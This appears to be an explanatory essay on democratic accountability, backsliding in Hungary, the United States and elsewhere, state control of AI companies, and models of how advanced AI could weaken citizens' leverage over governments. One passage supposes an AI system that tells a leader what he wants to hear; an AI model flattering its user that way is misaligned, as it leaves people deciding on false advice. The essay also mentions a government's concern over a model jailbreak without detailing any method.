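# Democratic accountability and the risk of authoritarian drift in a state that controls advanced AI

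## Democratic accountability and the ways a state can control AI

Democratic accountability means that those in power must explain what they do and that others can sanction or remove them for it. Governments have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their decisions, and those people provide much of the restraint on a democratic leader. Advanced AI, which can do much of the skilled work of states and economies at least as well as people can, may change this. An elected government might acquire systems that can search every record it holds, watch a city through its cameras, plan a military campaign and fly the drones that carry it out. Who could still stop that government from using those systems against its opponents, or against the voters who might remove it?

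Authoritarian drift, which political scientists also call democratic backsliding or autocratization, is a gradual loss of accountability in a state that still holds elections. It can happen without a coup. The opposite worry is that a democratic government will be too weak or too slow to govern AI at all, and will leave the power with companies, criminals or hostile states.

### What accountability consists of

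Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these are required. A minister who answers questions in parliament every week but cannot face consequences is not accountable in this sense.

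Political scientists sort accountability by its direction. Vertical accountability runs from the government to the citizens, through elections and political parties. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, for example, voters gave the Democrats control of Congress, in a vote that observers took as a referendum on government corruption, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Horizontal accountability runs between state institutions, and needs legislatures, courts and oversight agencies that can demand information from the executive and punish improper behaviour. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interprets both chambers' versions of that year's annual defence bill as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate's version would restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives,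 which is a small penalty but does not have to wait for an election.

Checks and balances are the powers by which legislatures, courts and other bodies can limit the executive, and be limited in turn. In *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies*, O'Donnell (1998) explained why a democracy needs them as well as elections. Elections come only periodically, and it was unclear how well they worked as a sanction in the newer democracies he studied, where parties were unstable and policies were suddenly reversed. Press coverage and public protest matter a great deal, but O'Donnell warned that without state agencies that can investigate and assign responsibility, they may produce only a general disaffection with the government or even with the regime.

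The press and civil society provide a third type of accountability, which *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) calls diagonal accountability. Journalists can expose misconduct but cannot penalise it, so they depend on voters, legislators or judges to act on what they publish. The paper counts only constraints that operate in practice, so a court with formal powers that no judge dares to use adds little to a country's score.

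Their measurements cover 177 polities from 1900 to 2016, and they are relevant to authoritarian drift because the types of accountability do not always change together. In South Africa, horizontal accountability began to improve in 1984 and diagonal accountability in 1990, with the release of political prisoners, but vertical accountability reached higher levels only after the 1994 elections. In 2016, Iran had low accountability overall but fairly strong oversight bodies, while Bangladesh had weak oversight and a civil society close to the world average in strength. Countries that do well on one type mostly do well on the others (the correlation between vertical and horizontal accountability is 0.72), and large gaps are more typical of states where accountability is already low. Still, continued elections are not enough to show that the other constraints remain in place.

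### The people between a decision and its effect

Suppose a head of government wants the police to identify and detain the organisers of a lawful protest. Nothing happens until other people act on that wish, and several others can intervene before or after they do.

| Who | Their part in the order | What they can do against it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Turn it into instructions, lists and budgets | Object, delay, resign, alert an inspector or a reporter |
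| Soldiers and police | Carry it out | Refuse, or comply half-heartedly |
| Suppliers | Provide software, data and equipment | Decline the work, or limit what the product may do |
| Legislators | Vote the money and write the law behind it | Withhold funds, demand documents, change the law |
| Judges | Rule on it when someone brings a case | Declare it unlawful and order a halt |
| Journalists | Find out and publish | Inform all the others |
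| Voters | Live with the result | Remove the government at the next election |

A government needs officials, soldiers and suppliers to carry out its orders. If enough of them refuse, an order fails, whatever the law says. Legislators, judges, journalists and voters don't carry out orders, and they can act only on what they know. Much of what they know comes from the people who do, such as an official who testifies, an officer who complains or an engineer who talks to a reporter. Replacing an official with an AI system therefore removes someone who could refuse an order and possibly someone who could tell others about it. The system could also leave a fuller record than any official would, but this helps accountability only if someone outside the executive has the right to read it.

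These people also slow the state down, which may matter in a military contest. A 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, contrasts China, which can immediately put its technology sector to work for its army, with the United States, which "has to pass a bill first." In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon declared that the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh those of moving imperfectly.

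### Buyer, regulator, compeller, owner

A state can control AI without building it. Its power to make demands of the companies that build AI, and who can object to those demands, depend on the legal form of its control.

When the state buys AI, it gets what the contract allows. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, was the first to deploy frontier models (the most capable of their time) on classified government networks, and in July 2025 it held a $200 million Department of Defense contract, as The Cipher Brief recounts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also has a Pentagon contract. The military can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it cannot build them into weapons or equipment that troops carry. A supplier under contract keeps some power to refuse, and Anthropic and the Pentagon later clashed over that power. Legislators also influence purchases. Congress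 has barred the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from using the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and has told the Pentagon to set up a department-wide framework for assessing and procuring AI.

As a regulator, the state sets conditions that apply to every company of a given kind. The European Union does this in advance, most prominently through its AI Act of 2024. American officials have mostly preferred to enforce existing law after something goes wrong. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, drew that contrast in September 2026 and favored the American approach, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. At the end of that month, the leading American companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls and outside audits.

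Compulsion means that the state orders a particular company to do something, or to stop. The best-known American instrument is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Its main powers, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), let the president require companies to put government orders first when national defence needs them, offer loans and other incentives to raise production, and set up voluntary agreements with industry. Presidents have used it for medical supplies in the COVID-19 pandemic, for baby formula and for California's electricity. Joe Biden relied on it in 2023 to make AI companies share safety test results with the government, in an order that Donald Trump later repealed. During the war with Iran in 2026, Trump invoked the part on voluntary agreements to speed up munitions production, as CBS News' *Trump invokes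 Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports. In February 2026, defence officials threatened to use the act in a new way against Anthropic. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that no government had ever used it to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

Four months later, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an actual order to an AI company under a different law. It directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The government was concerned about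 a possible "jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, as reported in Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the concern in detail, officials described one limited method only orally, and other public models could find the same software flaws. If that account is right, the order was weak on the duty to explain, the first element of Bovens's definition of accountability. The government may have had good reasons that it could not put in a letter, a common difficulty in national security.

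A state may also compel a company through a threat that no official puts in writing. Berliner Zeitung's *Bericht* summarises a November 2026 Washington Post report that senior Pentagon officials had discussed using the Defense Production Act to press the chipmaker Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang as its chief executive. The act offers no clear way to install an executive, but a source said the government could have used it to push more of Nvidia's production towards military projects. The Pentagon denies that the conversations took place, and it is unclear whether anyone conveyed such a threat to Nvidia. The case would matter even as a hypothetical, because judges can review a formal order far more easily than an implied threat.

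The remaining form of control is ownership. The US government has taken stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, cited by CBS News. The largest is about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Owning shares doesn't always bring control. The Intel stake came with no board seat, as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes, whereas a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets the government veto some of the company's decisions. Government ownership of AI developers is still only an idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a 5% public stake in each leading AI company, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Trump told TIME that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Asked whether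 the government should do so, Michael said "I hope not".

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that a government should be neutral towards the companies it regulates and buys from, and cannot be if it also owns part of some of them. He adds that the administration built its portfolio without the approval of Congress, which did authorise the 2008 bank rescues. Some Democratic lawmakers have asked for documents on several of the deals. Their party will have a majority from January 2027 and will then be in a much better position to insist on getting them.

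The United States has thus used or openly considered all four forms, which is one reason so much of the evidence is American. The European Union is distinctive for regulating AI in advance. Britain's AI safety body tested Fable 5's safeguards with Anthropic before release, and such testing gives a government knowledge of a model but not control over it. Ukraine stands out for using AI in wartime, both in autonomous drones and to adapt rapidly on the battlefield.

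### What the systems can and cannot do in late 2026

Frontier models can find and repair flaws in large bodies of software, which helps both defenders and attackers of government networks. A security specialist told The Cipher Brief that American forces already use AI in intelligence and planning, largely through platforms from companies such as Palantir. The safeguards on frontier models remain imperfect, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Most military AI also needs a network connection, which an enemy would try to cut. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, says the Pentagon's main obstacle is turning prototypes into systems that commanders can trust, with clean data, clear authority and a record that others can audit. A government in late 2026 therefore has AI that can help greatly with analysis and cyber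 operations, but much less that it could safely leave to run a ministry or fight a battle unattended. The limits on unattended use come partly from engineering and procurement, so they may not last.

### Answers to the question of trust

Whether a democratic state can be trusted with such systems as they improve is a matter on which writers differ widely.

- Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level across most tasks) could push a society towards a despotic state or an absent one, and that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" between the two, which new institutions and technical safeguards would have to keep open.
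- Bullock, in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, puts the practical side of this as a problem of pace, in which a government that adopts AI too slowly loses to bad actors and one that adopts it too fast opens the door to surveillance.
- Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* takes weakness to be the default, with slow governments breaking up or shrinking to a few core functions.
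- *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) locates the danger in the state's loss of its need for citizens' labour, taxes and military service, a need that may have kept governments responsive even more than elections have.
- Carvalho (2025) describes an unlikely but extreme outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.
- *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* goes further and treats that end as the expected result of artificial superintelligence, in part because fixed rules and protected rights lose much of their rationale if a benevolent ruler could judge every case better.
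- Michael would keep the government out of the ownership of AI companies and rely on existing law, though he too warns against leaving great power with a few AI executives.
- Among the possibilities that Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists for the period after someone builds AGI is that not much happens, because progress meets bottlenecks, competitors catch up and existing governments cope.

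## How elected governments have weakened their own checks

No democracy has had advanced AI for long, so the evidence on how accountability fails has to come from elected governments that weakened it by ordinary means. The main pattern is executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power step by step, often legally. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, found that open-ended coups and blatant election-day fraud had declined since the Cold War, while executive aggrandizement and subtler manipulation of elections had increased. She considered these newer methods especially vexing because democratic institutions lend them legitimacy. For example, when an elected parliament passes a law on judges' careers, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the law improves the courts or brings them under political control.

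### The usual steps

Backsliding begins with an ordinary election victory, and what happens next depends heavily on parliament. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021) studies sixteen cases in Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and the United States, and attributes backsliding to polarization, the ruler's control of the legislature, and the small size of each abuse, which divides and disorients the opposition. An opposition party sounds alarmist if it calls the first small change the end of democracy, but if it waits, it may lose the means to object.

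A ruler who controls the legislature can replace the judges, prosecutors and election commissioners who decide whether the government has kept to the rules. In Slovakia in 2024, Robert Fico's government closed the Special Prosecutor's Office and took direct control of law enforcement, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg publishes the report annually and rates democracies with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. V-Dem counted 44 countries as becoming more autocratic in 2025, and in 25 of them the electoral authorities had lost autonomy.

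Pressure on the media and opponents is even more common. Governments had increased censorship in 32 of the 44 countries and repression of civil society organisations in 30. Journalists were censoring themselves more in 26.

Once the courts no longer object, a government can change the rules on how long it stays in power. El Salvador's constitution banned immediate re-election, but a Congress controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party replaced the Supreme Court judges. Bukele won a second term in 2024, and a year later Congress abolished presidential term limits.

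Governments take these steps in different orders. Nord and colleagues write that freedom of expression is often the first "domino" to fall, but they also place checks and balances among the first targets. Some declines do not fit the pattern. Peru has had seven presidents since its decline began in 2021, and some scholars blame its legislature.

### Hungary, 2010 to 2026

When Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party took office in 2010, Hungary was a liberal democracy with free elections and effective limits on the executive. Hungary adopted a new constitution in 2011, and a few months later Orbán removed András Baka, the head of the country's highest court, who had criticised his treatment of the judiciary (The Bulwark, *What Does Hungary's New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?*).

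That same year Fidesz used an ordinary kind of law to force out senior judges, cutting the retirement age for all judges to 62. The Court of Justice of the European Union found the cut unlawful in 2012. In 2013 the government lifted the retirement age so that five constitutional judges it favoured could stay, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026).

Other changes took longer. Orbán installed loyalists in constitutional offices and moved public assets into foundations, and state money supported a private media empire run by friendly oligarchs. Realtid's *Ungerns nya regering står inför krav på rättsreformer*, citing Human Rights Watch, reports that from 2020 the government ruled by decree under a state of emergency, with little parliamentary oversight. A February 2026 decree ordered courts to drop municipalities' lawsuits against a state tax. Adrienn Laczó, a judge who resigned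 in protest after 24 years, told Swedish television that judges were promoted for loyalty and that sensitive cases went to judges the government trusted.

Since 2018, V-Dem has classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy, a state that holds multiparty elections but lacks the freedoms that would make them fair. Hungary's score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.45 between 2009 and 2025, the largest fall among the 44 autocratizing countries.

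Yet Orbán lost the April 2026 election. Péter Magyar's Tisza party ended sixteen years of Fidesz rule and won a two-thirds majority, enough to change the constitution. In June the new government proposed an amendment that would end the term of President Tamás Sulyok, a Fidesz appointee, and introduce a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges. The court's president, Péter Polt, was 70. The public had five days to comment. Human Rights Watch accepted that Magyar had a mandate to reverse the stacking of institutions, but objected to the haste and lack of due process, and compared the plan with Fidesz's changes of 2011.

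Parliament passed the amendment. In July it elected a new constitutional judge with 138 of 199 votes, only days after Tisza nominated him, and Amnesty International complained that one party had again chosen a judge without consultation, according to ČT24's *Maďarský parlament schválil nového ústavního soudce. Jako za Orbána, zní kritika*. In August parliament elected Baka, the judge Orbán had removed, as president of Hungary.

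Magyar's defenders can reasonably reply that, although the constitution already allowed impeachment of the president, the constitutional court would have conducted it, and Orbán's ally led that court. If a government follows every procedure its predecessor designed, the predecessor's appointees may block it indefinitely. *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (Hanson, 2026) reports that many Hungarians broadly support the changes, though analysts warn of a backlash. But public support cannot replace due process, and a later government with two-thirds of the seats could cite the same precedent. Laczó expects the repair of the judiciary to take at least eight years, half the time Orbán had to change it.

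### Recovery in Poland and Brazil

V-Dem still classified Poland and Brazil as democracies when the opposition won there. Poland's decline began in 2015 under the Law and Justice party. A broad coalition under Donald Tusk took power after the 2023 election and began to restore freedom of expression and undo the party's hold on the state. By 2025 Poland had regained 0.23 on the liberal democracy index, but its score was still below the 2015 level. Some of the previous government's legacy has been hard to remove.

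Brazil's democratic decline began with the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff. It accelerated after Jair Bolsonaro's election in 2018, with attacks on the media and attempts to undermine elections, the legislature and the courts. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, backed by nine parties, defeated Bolsonaro in 2022. The courts later barred Bolsonaro from office and convicted him over an attempted coup.

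*Democracy in Trouble* compares countries where democracy survived with similar countries where it broke down. Incumbents in both groups used much the same tactics against the media, civil society and the judiciary. Where democracy survived, the incumbent had made critical errors, such as major policy blunders, and lost office as a result. This explanation is discouraging because, if it is right, survival depended more on the leader's mistakes than on the strength of the institutions. It is also vulnerable to hindsight, since a leader's errors are much easier to recognise after he has lost.

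### How often democracies survive

V-Dem counts an episode of autocratization when yearly falls of more than 0.01 on its electoral democracy index, which also runs from 0 to 1, add up to more than 0.1 within several years. A country that slips from 0.80 to 0.78, then 0.75, then 0.69 has lost 0.11 and qualifies, and V-Dem dates the episode back to the first fall. If the decline had stopped at 0.75, the country would not have qualified. The rule avoids false alarms, but it leaves democracies that stop a decline early out of the statistics on survival.

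*How Democracies Prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) used these episodes to separate two kinds of resilience: avoiding autocratization, and avoiding breakdown once autocratization has begun. Democracies have been good at avoiding autocratization since 1900, though the paper found them substantially weaker at this since the Cold War. Once an episode begins, only one democracy in five averts breakdown. Democracies with strong judicial constraints and a history of strong democratic institutions are more likely to avert it. Wealthier democracies are less likely to enter an episode, but no more likely to survive one.

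*When Autocratization Is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like a much more encouraging result. Of 198 episodes of autocratization between 1900 and 2023, 102 (52%) were "U-turns", in which democratization followed within five years of the end of the decline.

The results are compatible because they measure different things. Boese and colleagues studied whether democracies avoided breakdown. Nord and colleagues counted U-turns, which can come after a breakdown, and also included episodes that started in autocracies. A related V-Dem brief, Nord and Lindberg's *U-Turns* (2025), reports that 46% of the episodes that started in democracies led to a breakdown and then a reversal. Only 11% stopped before a breakdown, according to Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a European Union summary of the brief. The remaining 43% did neither. The gap between 11% and one in five may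 come from different editions of the data and different rules, but by either figure, few of these democracies avoided breakdown.

A country that loses its democracy and later regains it still spends years under a government that voters may be unable to remove, and the recovery may not last. Zambia had become a democracy again by 2022 but was back among the electoral autocracies in 2025, though it was so close to the boundary that the classification is uncertain.

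In *Democracy Report 2026*, 28 of the 44 countries in ongoing episodes were democracies at the start, and democracy has broken down in 15 of those 28 (54%). This count excludes episodes that have ended, whether they ended well, as in South Korea after a failed attempt at martial law in 2024, or in stable autocracy, as in Turkey. Of the 13 democracies that have not broken down, eight joined the list only in the latest two reports, so their outcomes are still open. None of these rates gives the odds for a particular country, because they pool rich states with poor ones and slow legal erosion with military coups.

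### The United States and other large democracies

V-Dem's 2026 report moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy for the first time in over 50 years. The country's liberal democracy score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries in one year. Hungary's Viktor Orbán took more than four years to produce a decline of that size, and India's Narendra Modi and Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan each took about a decade.

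The largest change was in Congress. V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, while its measure of judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues point to the administration's cancellation of spending that Congress had approved. They also note that the president issued 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all of them on minor matters. By their ratings, Congress had become unlikely to investigate unlawful conduct by the executive.

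V-Dem's experts rate elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still reflected the free and fair vote of 2024. Nord and colleagues therefore call the 2026 midterms decisive. A free and fair vote would show that vertical accountability still worked. If the opposition won control of Congress, it would also gain the committees and budget powers that horizontal accountability depends on.

| Country | V-Dem's class at the end of 2025 | Direction | Main reasons |
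|---|---|---|---|
| India | Electoral autocracy | Declining | Pressure on media, critics and civil society |
| United States | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Declining | Weaker checks, rule of law and free expression |
| Indonesia | Electoral autocracy, possibly a democracy | Declining | Weaker checks and a larger military role |
| Brazil | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Improving | Change of government in 2022 |
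| Mexico | Electoral autocracy, possibly a democracy | Declining | One party's dominance and the election of judges |
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Declining | Less freedom of expression and of the media |

"Possibly" marks countries whose scores lie so close to a boundary that measurement error could change their class. Germany, Japan and France remained liberal democracies.

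### Do the ratings exaggerate the decline?

Most of these figures depend on experts' judgement, which alarming news may influence. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023) looked instead at indicators that need less judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections. If leaders were tilting elections, they should be losing less often. The paper found little evidence of global decline over the previous decade. Little and Meng suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic, or that leaders may have turned to subtler methods that simple counts miss. They do not rule out a major decline that only expert judgement can detect, but they argue that the existing evidence does not justify claiming one.

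Freedom House, an American organisation that publishes its own ratings, replied in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that the disagreement comes from the range of indicators. One of Little and Meng's measures, lethal attacks on journalists, would not detect a government that buys newspapers through its friends. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* examined surveys of experts on American democracy and found that those who had coded for V-Dem, or who spoke out about democracy on Twitter, were no more pessimistic than the others. This is some evidence against bias, but it is indirect, as the paper concedes, because all the experts could have become more pessimistic together. Little and Meng later wrote that they had meant to provoke a debate, not to settle how global democracy had changed.

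Little and Meng's objection is strongest against claims about the whole world. V-Dem's headline finding, that democracy is back to its 1978 level, weights countries by population, so India affects it heavily. The simple average across countries has fallen only 10% from its 2012 peak. Hungary gives some support to each side. Orbán's defeat shows that voters in an "electoral autocracy" can still remove their government, which is the kind of evidence Little and Meng would count. But the dismissal of Baka, the change in the retirement age and the decree on the municipalities' lawsuits are on public record, and a count of election results would miss them. The American score is harder to judge. The cancellation of spending without Congress is documented, but how far congressional oversight has weakened is a matter of judgement, and so is the exact size of the fall in the score.

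### Which steps need people, time or information

The survival rates come from governments that needed people for every step, so they are not enough on their own to predict what will happen to a government with advanced AI. The individual steps are more informative. The table lists what each step has required, and the last column is inferred from those requirements.

| Step | What it has required | What AI could change |
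|---|---|---|
| Changing the law on courts and terms of office | A majority in parliament and a short legal text | Very little |
| Filling the state with loyalists | Years, and many people both loyal and competent | The number of such people, if software does the skilled work |
| Pressing media and civil society | Staff to watch them, and knowledge of their sources, funders and organisers | The cost of watching and of finding connections |
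| Ruling by decree | Officials to apply each decree to individual cases | The speed, and the number of officials who could object |
| Avoiding critical errors | Accurate information on policy and public opinion | The quality of the information, if the leader will listen |

Once Fidesz had its majority, it needed few people and little time to make the legal changes that did so much damage in Hungary. An AI system could have drafted the law on judges' retirement in seconds, but drafting it had not been an obstacle.

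The need for loyal staff was a much greater constraint. Promoting obedient judges and officials takes years, and a government that promotes for loyalty usually gives up some competence. If AI can supply that competence, an executive could fill the remaining posts with loyal people and lose less by it. Better analysis from AI might also have warned some would-be autocrats of the errors that *Democracy in Trouble* found behind their downfall. But leaders often make such mistakes against good advice, and a system that tells its user what he wants to hear would not help him.

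Opponents of a government also lack people, time and information. Small abuses disorient an opposition partly because nobody can read every decree, appointment and contract as it appears. If the documents are public, software that compares them could reveal a pattern while courts and voters can still act on it. It could also speed up recovery. Magyar's government has created an office to trace the networks through which Orbán's government moved public assets into private hands, and AI can shorten the work of following ownership through thousands of records. A government could use the same software to trace its critics' donors.

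## Why governments have depended on their citizens, and how AI could change that

Orbán's need for loyal and competent staff is an example of a much older dependence. Governments have relied on their populations for work, taxes and soldiers, and many scholars think rulers shared power largely because they could not get enough of these by force. If these scholars are right, AI that supplied work, revenue and fighting power would remove one of the reasons for democracy, even if nobody changed an election law.

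### What rulers got in return for rights

*Gradual Disempowerment* draws on the historical work of the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive and responsive because they relied on their citizens. States needed educated workers to compete economically, which gave them a reason to pay for schools, and motivated soldiers to fight large wars, which gave them a reason to extend political rights. Even tax collection works only if most people comply without being forced.

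Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews the literature on why elites gave up power voluntarily. Economic growth narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so the rich had less to fear from voters who wanted redistribution. Wars required mass armies and higher taxes, and people wanted the vote in exchange. Industry needed educated workers, although von Knebel notes that schooling took decades to pay off and benefited any single factory owner very little. Elites also feared revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform of 1832, is believed to have said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

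These explanations are compatible, and two well-known models make parts of them precise enough to show where AI would enter.

### The price of supporters

Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow set out the selectorate model in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In the model, a leader wants to stay in office and has revenue *R* to spend. The selectorate, *S*, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the people whose support the leader must keep to stay in power. In a democracy with universal suffrage, *S* is the whole electorate and *W* is very roughly half of it. In a military dictatorship, *W* may be a few hundred officers.

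The leader can buy public goods, *g*, which benefit everybody and cost *p* per unit, or give a private reward, *z*, to each member of the coalition. Spending cannot exceed revenue:

*pg* + *Wz* ≤ *R*

The leader keeps whatever is left over.

Suppose that *R* is 100 billion dollars and the leader spends all of it on private rewards. A million supporters would get 100,000 dollars each, and a thousand would get 100 million each. Suppose also that the same money, spent on public goods such as hospitals, courts and roads, would be worth 5,000 dollars to every citizen. Both groups would prefer the private rewards. But a leader who needed 25 million supporters could give them only 4,000 dollars each, and would do better to spend the money on public goods. With these numbers, this is true whenever the coalition exceeds 20 million people.

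The size of the coalition also affects loyalty. A supporter who helps a challenger into office may not get a place in the new coalition. If the challenger draws supporters at random from the selectorate, the chance of a place is *W*/*S*. That is one in two if the coalition is half the selectorate, but one in 10,000 if a thousand supporters come from a selectorate of ten million. Members of a small coalition therefore have much more to lose by defecting, and the leader can keep their loyalty without spending the whole budget.

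In the model, political institutions determine *W*, so software that does a police analyst's job does not change the number of votes a party needs. But it could reduce the number of people whose help a leader needs to ignore the vote. A president who loses an election and refuses to leave must persuade many soldiers, officials and police officers to cooperate. If a thousand people with automated systems could do their work, the president could afford to reward each of them lavishly. This goes beyond what the 2003 book claims, but it follows the same logic.

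### Repression, concession or revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson approach the question from the side of the excluded. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), they ask when an elite that faces unrest would rather give people the vote than repress them. A simplified version of their model needs five quantities:

- *Y* is the total income of the country.
- *θ* (theta) is the share of that income that goes to the elite.
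- *μ* (mu) is the share of all income that a revolution would destroy.
- *κ* (kappa) is the share of its own income that the elite loses if it represses.
- *t* is the share of its own income that the elite would lose to redistribution under democracy.

Citizens who revolt take everything that survives, (1 − *μ*)*Y*. If they don't revolt, they have (1 − *θ*)*Y*. They therefore gain from revolting when *θ* is greater than *μ*, meaning that the elite's share is larger than the share a revolution would destroy. An elite facing this threat keeps (1 − *κ*)*θY* if it represses and (1 − *t*)*θY* if it concedes. It concedes when it would lose less by conceding than by repressing (*t* < *κ*), as long as the concession also leaves citizens better off than a revolution would.

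Suppose a country's income is 100 billion dollars, of which the elite gets 60 billion and the citizens get 40 billion. A revolution would destroy half of the total but leave the citizens with the remaining 50 billion, so their threat to revolt is credible. Repression would cost the elite 30% of its income, leaving it with 42 billion. Democracy would cost it 20%, leaving it with 48 billion and the citizens with 52 billion, so the elite concedes democracy.

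If automated policing cut the cost of repression to 10%, the elite would keep 54 billion by repressing, and would no longer concede. Or suppose surveillance made any revolution so long and destructive that only 30 billion would be left afterward. The citizens would then be better off with the 40 billion they already have. The elite would not have to repress or concede, and the country would look calm from outside.

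Acemoglu and Robinson argue that an elite may offer votes instead of money because it can withdraw a promise of money as soon as the crowd goes home. Voting rights are harder to withdraw, so the promise is more credible. This matters for existing democracies, where citizens already have those rights and an elite that wants them back has to dismantle the system or stage a coup. AI might make that easier too, but it is a larger step than refusing to share power in the first place.

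Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind democracy. He cites the weak global correlation between an armed citizenry and democratic government. He also cites Libya, where people owned 15.5 guns per 100 inhabitants in 2007 but still needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat of revolt, because people can also bring down a government by going on strike, or when the soldiers sent to stop them refuse to fire.

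The table applies both models to advanced AI. Its entries are inferences from the models, and nobody has measured them.

| Quantity | How AI could change it | Effect on citizens' leverage |
|---|---|---|
| *W*, supporters the leader needs | Fewer in practice, if software replaces officials and soldiers | Weaker |
| *R*, revenue | Higher, and less dependent on wages | Weaker, if the state collects it |
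| *p*, price of public goods | Lower, for example for medical advice or teaching | None directly, but leaders have more reason to provide them |
| *κ*, cost of repression | Lower, with automated surveillance and policing | Weaker |
| *μ*, cost of revolution | Higher if police can stop a movement early, lower if AI helps people organise | Either |
| *θ*, the elite's share of income | Higher, as income moves from workers to owners | Stronger motive to revolt, but fewer resources for it |

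### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) combine the loss of revenue from citizens with the fall in the cost of controlling them. They use "powerful actors" to mean states, companies and other large organisations. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Powerful actors look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits, or can affect who holds power.
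2. AI will do most work better and more cheaply than people.
3. States and companies will then earn their money from AI, and spending on schools, salaries and welfare will bring them no return.
4. People without earnings lose their bargaining power, and a state with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could spot and defeat a revolt.
5. Powerful actors will therefore stop investing in people, and states will drift towards entrenched authoritarianism.

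The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and worse government. Such countries are often rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource and need little from taxpayers. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts a stronger effect from AI, because oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army. Drago and Laine acknowledge that an incentive doesn't make an outcome certain, because cultures, governments and institutions have a lot of inertia.

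A simple formula supports the claim that wages could stop paying for the state. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, take it from the economists Korinek and Lockwood. The most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP, is

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

where *α* (alpha) is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and *ε* (epsilon) reflects how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. American workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, so *α* is about 0.4. If *ε* were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the ceiling would be 46% of GDP. If AI raised *α* to 0.9, the ceiling would fall below 10%.

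The government would then have to tax something else, such as companies, consumption or AI itself. Some of these taxes would still leave it dependent on its citizens. Irwin and colleagues expect consumption taxes to be the main substitute for as long as people do most of the consuming, and a government that relies on sales taxes still wants people to have money to spend. Drago and Laine argue that much of the economy could eventually run without human consumers, with companies selling to one another and to states, but this is a considerably stronger assumption than the automation of work.

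### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and his co-authors reach a related conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but they argue that people could lose their influence without anyone intending it. In their account, economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want because people vote and choose what to buy, and because all three systems need human work and thought. As AI replaces that work, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their votes and purchases lose much of their effect too. Where a system already rewards harmful conduct, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. A loss of influence in one system also spreads to the others, as when companies use their economic power to shape laws. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.

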